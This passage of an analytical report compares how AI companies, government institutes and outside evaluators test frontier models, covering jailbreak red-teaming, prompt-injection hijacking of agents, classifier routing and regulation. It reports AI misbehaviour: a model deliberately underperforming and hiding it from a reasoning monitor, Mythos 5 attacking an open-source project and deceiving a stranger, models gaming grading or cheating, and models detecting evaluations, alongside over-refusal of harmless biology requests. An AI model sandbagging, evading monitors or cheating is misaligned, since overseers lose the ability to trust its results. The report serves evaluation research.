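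For Critical biology, OpenAI did use a helpful-only version, which scored about the same as the ordinary one. On one test, predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says it was difficult to set. Astra scored well below it, and below the thresholds on the other three tests. These tests measure skills that might contribute to designing a dangerous virus, so the result depends on how good a proxy they are.

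To test Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra could search the web and use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser they had supplied lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

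OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems. Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so a company that had only that result could reasonably have put Astra below the threshold. This is a reason not to base the classification on a single test.

The card is uneven about how much effort went into each kind of test.

| Test | What OpenAI or its partners tested | Effort reported |
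|---|---|---|
| High biology | Safety-trained model, with refusals counted as correct | Four question sets |
| Critical biology | Ordinary and helpful-only versions | Four prediction tasks |
| Browser and operating system | Astra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with up to 64 subagents | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system |
| Automated red-teaming | Model with its safeguards | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work |
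| Outside red-teaming | Model with its safeguards, plus feedback on what had blocked each request | Four companies, hours not given |

Assuming a price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the automated red-teaming cost at least $300,000, a hundred times the budget of Heron's criminals. The true cost was higher because OpenAI's figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack. The red-teaming system could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which real criminals can't. The system found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

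The four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but without the number of hours they spent, readers can't tell whether they searched for an afternoon or a month. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI measured that ability by running the jailbroken model on ExploitBench, one of its capability tests. Heron's company never made this measurement.

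The threat model in OpenAI's Astra card includes misuse chains, in which a user combines acceptable steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful project. The red-teaming covered sustained interactions, but the card doesn't describe a test in which an attacker splits a project between several accounts or uses another company's model for part of it. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound that fine-tuning could raise.

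### One model in two forms

Anthropic divides the work differently because it sells the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers both. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and hacking.

A capability result for Mythos is a good guide to what an attacker would get from Fable after defeating its safeguards. Safeguard results don't transfer this way because the two forms of the model have different safeguards. Anthropic has to attack Fable as the public gets it, and decide separately whether it can trust the users of Mythos.

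Tendencies should mostly carry over between releases built on the same underlying model. When Anthropic launched the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June, it reported that Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5 because the two shared an underlying model. In AISI's October simulations, however, the figures were 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. Both results can be correct, because AISI had chosen an unusually tempting situation, but anyone deciding in June whether to release Mythos 5 would have seen only the reassuring one.

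Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the structure of the company's framework. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it presents a threat model, an assessment of the Critical Capability Level, and then outside testing. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. The section on elicitation is about one page long and the assessment about five, although the assessment is only as good as the elicitation.

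Google also tested for unrequested harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. So all three companies now test propensity in some form, which Heron's company didn't.

### If the first test misses the danger

Suppose a new model really is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that the capability test misses this, and a 10% chance that the red team overlooks a serious hole in the safeguards. If the company gave every model its strongest safeguards, the only way to release this one with a serious hole would be a mistake by the red team, so the risk would be 10%. If the company adds those safeguards only after a model crosses the threshold, it can also fail at the first step:

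0.10 + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.19

So the threshold nearly doubles the risk, to 19%. In return, the company avoids adding unnecessary safeguards to harmless models. The figures are invented, and a model below the threshold would still have ordinary safeguards, but mistakes in the first test add to mistakes in the second.

The frameworks require less testing, as well as fewer safeguards, for models below their capability thresholds. If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. OpenAI says it may also ask outsiders to attack its safeguards, particularly for models above its High threshold. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model far enough from the thresholds needed only the company's lower standard of protection. A red team could test fully to that standard without trying the attacks that matter.

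OpenAI judged its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to be High in hacking, one level below Astra, and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models. It also skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the High tests are about fixing laboratory problems and the Critical tests are about biological design, so a low score on the High tests is only indirect evidence of how Luna would do on the Critical ones.

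Models with the same label can also have very different safeguards. OpenAI treats all three GPT-6 models as High in biology. With the surrounding safeguards off, Astra refused a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at severe biological harm 98.2% of the time, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. The classifiers on the finished products should narrow the gap, but a customer or regulator can't tell from the label alone how well a model resists attack.

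A model could undermine the first test by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide its underperformance, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbagged on its real tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag, so it has to rely on the cautious estimate.

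### Acting before the answer is clear

If a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can protect itself against a miss by acting as if the model has. In the example above, if this cut the chance of a miss from 10% to 2%, the total risk would fall from 19% to about 12%. OpenAI's announcement in August supports this practice, because the company had already tightened its internal controls when it concluded four weeks later that Astra was Critical.

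Biology is less clear. OpenAI calls its High rating for Astra precautionary and says that laboratory studies could change it. In Active Site's trial of older models, AI barely helped novices finish the laboratory work, which is some reason to think the rating may be too cautious. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may also be close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to show differences between strong models, and OpenAI may retire them.

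Stricter safeguards also block some legitimate users. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. For a company with millions of users, an increase of a few percentage points could frustrate many students and scientists. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Fable 5 passes a very broad range of biology questions to an older model.

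Precaution can justify adding safeguards, but no amount of it shows whether they work. A developer that always assumes the worst about its models' abilities therefore relies almost entirely on its red team.

### Does it help to restrict who gets the model?

Anthropic went beyond safeguards with Claude Mythos Preview by not offering it to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April describes the model as showing "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

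Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went first to Glasswing partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic warned that Fable's precautions were imperfect and could sometimes hinder performance when they shouldn't.

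If a company passes flagged requests to an older, weaker model instead of refusing them, legitimate users still get an answer, so the company can let its classifier flag more requests. An attacker who triggers the classifier gets only what the older model would give anyone.

How much this helps depends on how often an attacker can try again. Suppose an older Heron can solve 12 of the 23 tasks that the new one can, and the company sends suspicious requests to the older version. If the classifier catches 70% of requests about the other 11 tasks, an attacker who asks once for each will get about 3 of them, for a total of 15, which is below the threshold of 20. If the attacker tries up to five phrasings of each request, and each has an independent 30% chance of getting through, the chance of success on each task rises to 83%. The attacker then gets about 9 of the 11, for a total of 21. Real attempts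 aren't independent, but the example shows why routing needs account monitoring as well. A company that bans people after a few flagged requests prevents most of these retries.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also can't help when a jailbreak gets past the classifier that triggers the fallback. The jailbreak reported before Fable's suspension in June may have done this.

The restriction on Mythos Preview probably worked better against ordinary criminals, since they couldn't open an account. But it was temporary. If open-weight models could match so large a jump at all, they would have caught up between August and November 2026, based on AISI's estimate of their lag. The benefit therefore depends on how many flaws the selected organisations fixed in the meantime.

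By the autumn, Google and OpenAI were doing something similar. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google gave defenders the first access to Argon. Argon's safety report describes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

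With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. OpenAI's judgement of who the user is then replaces Astra's refusal as the main safeguard for these requests. OpenAI recognises that criminals could take over a trusted account, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security. A red team that tested only standard access would miss this route, so the vetting and the account security need testing too.

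Restricting access also doesn't control what the model does on its own. Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project in July while AISI, one of the most trustworthy customers Anthropic could have chosen, was using it.

### What the companies keep to themselves

OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because some of the flaws may still be unpatched. It also withholds the three biological scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, saying they could help someone plan an attack, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. Its framework also allows it to redact results to protect intellectual property. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods among the things Anthropic hasn't disclosed about its June models.

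Critics reply that the published documents give readers too little to check. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that companies compress their internal evidence into scorecards and statements about thresholds, then cite their own policies in support. Google, for example, spread its evidence on Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests on which the rest of it depends.

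A company can also avoid publishing a report by deciding that a model doesn't need one. In April 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI would not release a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it wasn't "a frontier model". Google said at the time that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. One critic worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

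The companies' case for withholding details is strong for anything an attacker could use directly, such as a working exploit or a plan for making a pathogen. It is much weaker for the facts readers need to interpret a test. Knowing how many hours four red-teaming companies spent on Astra wouldn't help anyone break into it, and neither would knowing the token budget of a capability test or the reasons for choosing a threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' tests and looks for this kind of information, including the test environment and the elicitation set-up.

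Secrecy matters more for capability tests than for safeguard tests. Anyone with an account can attack the finished product, so outsiders can rank safeguards without the companies' help. But they can't repeat a capability test on a helpful-only model unless the company provides the model. Yet companies rely on that test to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

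## How do governments test, and what do they require?

A government institute is more likely than most outsiders to get a helpful-only model from a company. If a model is open-weight, the institute can download the weights and test them however it likes, without asking the company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 this way in the summer of 2026, after the Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June.

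### One model, three sets of tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has separate parts for capability, agent security and safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. That lag is at the short end of AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months.

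To put models on a common scale, CAISI uses *item response theory*, a method from human exams. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a table of results, which for the overall ranking came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It scales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model rated 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

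Such a rating is useful for showing how far one model trails another, but much less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because nobody knows what rating a model would need for a criminal group to break into a company with it. Heron's company at least set a threshold in advance, as a number of tasks, while CAISI set none for GLM-5.2.

CAISI put moderate effort into elicitation. It ran agents in a simple scaffold, with one budget for each benchmark. For one set of hacking challenges, the limit was 1 million weighted tokens, where output counts in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones, and rereads its own history until its total input reaches 20 million would use only 715,000 weighted tokens. The cap therefore allows more work than the figure suggests, but because there was only one cap, readers can't tell whether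 a larger one would have raised scores. Prompts also affected scores, which were 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

CAISI says exactly which safeguards were on.

| Test | Claude and GPT models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | System-level safeguards off, trained-in refusals on | Trained-in refusals on |
| Agent security and safeguards | Both on, as the public gets them | Trained-in refusals on |

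Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers gets no classifiers or account monitoring, so CAISI added none and tested the same version both times. The two results can therefore be combined, unlike Heron's, which described different versions of the model. If GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% on a test of building attacks and doesn't refuse the work, a user gets roughly that level of performance. The same inference doesn't hold for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1% with its system-level safeguards off.

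### Who is the attacker?

The agent security tests involve an attacker who isn't the user. A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and if an agent follows them while reading its owner's inbox, the stranger has hijacked it. CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and tried to get each model to carry out four malicious tasks. For each task and each place the instructions could be hidden, it chose whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on that model in practice runs. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test.

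CAISI also used an automated red-teaming system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones, though the test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

Resistance to hijacking is probably more useful in an open-weight model than refusals are. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 has good reason to remove its refusals, but a business that uses it to sort email wants it to ignore strangers' instructions and has no reason to weaken that protection on purpose.

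In the safeguard tests, the attacker is the user. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a plainly stated malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The model still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which an agent gets a known flaw in V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and has to build an attack that exploits it. The model never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when the request isn't framed as openly malicious. A tester who used only the 30 openly malicious requests would have thought the model was well protected.

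### What CAISI left unmeasured

CAISI writes that its safeguard results "provide a lower bound by measuring the ease of misusing model capabilities" through prompts alone. They are a lower bound because people can also remove an open-weight model's trained-in safeguards, and CAISI states that it tested no models altered in this way.

CAISI did not measure the risk from somebody changing GLM-5.2's weights. For hacking, that risk may not be much greater than what CAISI found. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training added almost nothing to the hacking ability of OpenAI's gpt-oss. But gpt-oss is only one older model, so its result is weak reassurance about GLM-5.2.

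CAISI's testing has a bigger gap in biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, and it ran no test of dangerous biological ability. The closest test is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. So the public doesn't know whether GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a pathogen, either as released or after retraining.

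CAISI could have filled some of this gap cheaply. It already had the weights on its own servers, and FAR.AI's toolkit for removing safeguards is free. Repeating the tests on a copy with its refusals removed would have shown how much capability the original tests missed because the model refused. Teaching the model new skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, takes longer and needs suitable data, so it was reasonable to publish a quick assessment first. The assessment's cover is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, though its text includes a share valuation from 17 July. A slower follow-up would still be useful because the copies people have downloaded will remain available.

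### Kimi K3, a week after release

CAISI worked even faster on the next big Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with the UK's AISI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Testing an open-weight model at this stage is useful because the developer can still hold back the weights. But the institutes didn't have the weights yet either, and they ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

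On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, so one institute's scores on the same benchmark can differ by a few points. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so the overall score doesn't show how far Kimi K3 got. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is getting the target to run any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

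The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45% (at 95% confidence). The institutes conclude from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. That seems right, though the test network has no active defenders.

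The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, which is the right way to compare abilities but understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive work, so a criminal can use all of its abilities, whereas the American models' classifiers normally block some requests. The difference can be large: GPT-6 Astra with standard access completed hardly any requests for a demonstration exploit. For someone who can't find a jailbreak, Kimi K3 may be the more useful hacking tool even though it is clearly the weaker model.

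### How the UK institute divides the work

AISI has different teams for different kinds of test, and the labels on its posts roughly show which team does what. Its Chem-Bio team did the studies of filtered training data and of agents that rebuild restricted biological tools. Its Red Team produced the principles for safeguard evaluation. The Red Team label also covers the study of cheating, the simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

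At AISI, the people who attack safeguards also test what a model does without being asked, which makes sense because both jobs require imagining how something could go wrong and building a situation in which it might. A separate Control Red Team stress-tests the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models. If Heron's company had worked with AISI, someone at AISI would have been responsible for testing most of what the company's two teams missed.

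Coverage like this doesn't guarantee a single judgement about a model before its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its results on the model's supply-chain attacks on 28 September. AISI had tested the model earlier, so OpenAI may well have known the results, but customers had to wait 25 days after the release to see them.

AISI's access to models depends on agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced one with Microsoft that covers high-risk capability evaluation, safeguard testing and research on how society can cope with AI risks. It expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and had earlier described voluntary collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models. Under voluntary agreements, companies can show AISI model versions that no one else outside the company sees, but they decide what AISI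 may do with them, which is one likely reason AISI often can't fine-tune the models it tests.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security expertise and information when they assess risks. Access to a model alone can't provide this advantage. An official who knows how real criminal groups work can write a better threat model than a company guessing from news reports. AISI also said at the time that it focused on systems likely to match or beat the most capable ones available. This is the best way to find new dangers early, but cheaper models with weaker safeguards, such as GPT-6 Luna, could get less attention than their number of users deserves.

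AISI now measures how scores change with the token budget, whereas CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at one budget per benchmark. Testing at several budgets takes more compute, so AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable. Suppose Heron's testers planned ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and 30 gave clear results after four. Stopping there would save 180 attempts, enough for nine more at each of the other 20 tasks.

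In October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks frontier companies most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. Companies can ignore this advice, but it may still matter a good deal, because several rules call for companies to follow the state of the art without defining it, so someone else has to work out what it is.

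### A hacking test that the public can't see

The American government has a second testing programme, which is classified. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

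The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A participating company can ask whether its model is over the threshold. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or mandatory permission before release.

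The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* mount. The public does know the order's outline and that the tests are voluntary. The tests measure offensive hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

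Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. Some tasks might also reveal flaws in real systems. But the government, like the companies, could publish the token budget, scaffold type and safeguard settings without disclosing any tasks. Outsiders need those facts to judge whether condition A holds.

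The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none. Both changes would slow the process a little, but the criteria could be public from the start and would cost very little.

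The bigger limitation is that the order provides for a capability evaluation in only one subject, with no tests of safeguards, biology, or harm the model does unasked. The time allowed is also short. A full 30 days would be about enough for the capability test alone, since METR thought a small, experienced team could do decent elicitation within a month. Although the testing is voluntary, the government evidently has other ways to act when it is worried about a model. Ten days after the order, it barred non-US citizens from using Claude Fable 5.

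### Does CAISI still publish?

CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, which is hard to reconcile with reports in June of a halt at the center. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. According to its NIST page of the same name, the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, and makes voluntary agreements with developers.

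Both July assessments concern Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. In 2024, by contrast, CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI published posts on the evaluations that November and December. If the most serious tests of American models now take place inside the classified process, the public could have better government evidence about GLM-5.2 than about the models more Americans use.

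The center's latest public project is a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI developed it with the center under an agreement announced in February 2025. Its 600 questions are ambiguous, as much real chemistry is, because the same process can make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

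DualChem is a step towards closing the gap because it measures both accuracy and willingness to answer on the same questions. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured only willingness to answer. Scale says it also wanted to study how much uplift novices get, but measuring that would require a trial with novices, like those in biology.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

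*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting.

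The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They have no deadline, and the companies will choose and presumably pay them. An auditor could still do a lot of good. One who asked Heron's company how many hours its red team had spent, or whether anyone had run the 50 tasks on the finished product, would have found the main weaknesses in a morning. Whether auditors ask such questions will depend on the standards, which the companies are writing for themselves.

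### What Europe and California ask for

The EU is more specific about the tests. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Red-teaming is therefore part of model evaluation under EU law. The EU's Code of Practice explains how a company can meet this requirement.

The Code commits companies to elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant misusers could and to attack its safeguards, which comes closer to conditions A and B than anything in the American rules. It also covers the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Companies must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they search and can't find anyone qualified. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control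 over a model, so the Code covers unrequested harm as well.

How much testing the Code requires depends largely on who counts as a relevant misuser. A company that considers only petty criminals can test on a low budget and still keep its promise. The Code also doesn't specify how many tokens or hours a test should take. This is probably the right choice, because AISI's work on token budgets shows that any figure would soon be out of date. But a regulator then has to know what good elicitation currently looks like to recognise a poor attempt.

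California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they use third parties to check. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify how thoroughly developers must test a model's capabilities or how long they must attack its safeguards, and it doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

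Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad tests, while waiting for better evidence could leave people unprotected. On their account, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents; until both are in place, the law relies more on trusting companies than on checking them.

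Disclosure would have helped somewhat with Heron, because the company would have had to publish its results and a competent reader might have noticed that nobody had tested the finished product on the 50 tasks. But a company can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing a weak test. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so most fraud doesn't qualify. Companies have to report certain safety incidents to the state, but Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project probably wouldn't have counted, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

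| Rule | How hard to push the model | Attacks on safeguards | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified hacking benchmark | None in the order | By government agencies, if the company volunteers |
| White House accord | No public standard | Auditor checks internal controls | Auditor whom the company hires |
| EU Code of Practice | At least as hard as relevant misusers could | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks | Required, with exceptions |
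| California's SB 53 | Company describes its own approach | Company describes its own approach | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |

The EU Code is the only one of the four that clearly covers both low effort and retraining. None does much about misuse chains. The Code covers a chain if the company has included it in its risk scenarios, but a rule that applies to one company at a time is badly suited to stopping an attacker who uses two companies' models.

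AISI and CAISI are in a better position because they test closed models from several companies alongside the best open ones. They could give an attacker both Kimi K3 and a closed model with its safeguards on, and have the attacker use the two together on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reaches step 17 on its own. If the two together usually reached step 25, the closed model's safeguards would be letting through a lot of help that testers would not find by testing that model alone.

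## How do outside evaluators compare with companies and governments?

By May 2026, every major American AI company had agreed to let CAISI test its models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Private evaluators get less consistent access. One may receive a version of a model that never refuses, while another has only the access a paying customer has.

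An outside evaluator hired by Heron's company could compare the finished product with the unprotected model only if the company let it use both.

### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Question the evaluator can answer |
|---|---|
| Public product | Do the safeguards hold against an ordinary customer? |
| Classifiers switched off | What does the model do when only its trained-in refusals remain? |
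| Helpful-only model | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail through inability or sandbagging, and did it cheat when it succeeded? |
| Fine-tuning | Could more training reveal a hidden skill or add a missing one? |
| Weights | What is happening inside the model, and what could a thief do with it? |
| Internal documents and staff | Do the company's own tests, monitoring and incident records support its claims? |

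*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three levels. With *black-box* access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the responses. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. *White-box* access gives full access to the internals.

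Access to a helpful-only model, a version that never refuses, counts as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only the model's outputs. Two evaluators can therefore both report black-box access even if one attacked the product customers get and the other measured the helpful-only version.

Grey-box access can save a lot of testing. Suppose Heron gives a particular one-word dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with *log-probabilities*, which show how likely the model is to produce each next token, could get the rate from a single attempt. This works much less well for a long hacking task, because a model can complete it in too many ways to list.

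Access to a model's reasoning can show evaluators problems that good scores don't reveal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it didn't seem to be sandbagging. But its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these runs, compared with none of the comparison runs.

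But outside evaluators can recognize this problem without being able to solve it. Apollo couldn't produce any meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being evaluated, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on the model's system card.

Even a government institute may not get the same access from every company. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether models would sabotage AI safety research, they had access to the full reasoning of three Claude models but not of GPT-5. Good behaviour from GPT-5 was therefore weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a Claude model.

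Internal information can help evaluators salvage a test that has gone wrong. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's Codex scaffold and some information about internal incidents. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

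METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion seems reasonable, but an outside evaluation is less independent than it looks when it relies on the company's own scores.

### Is a week enough?

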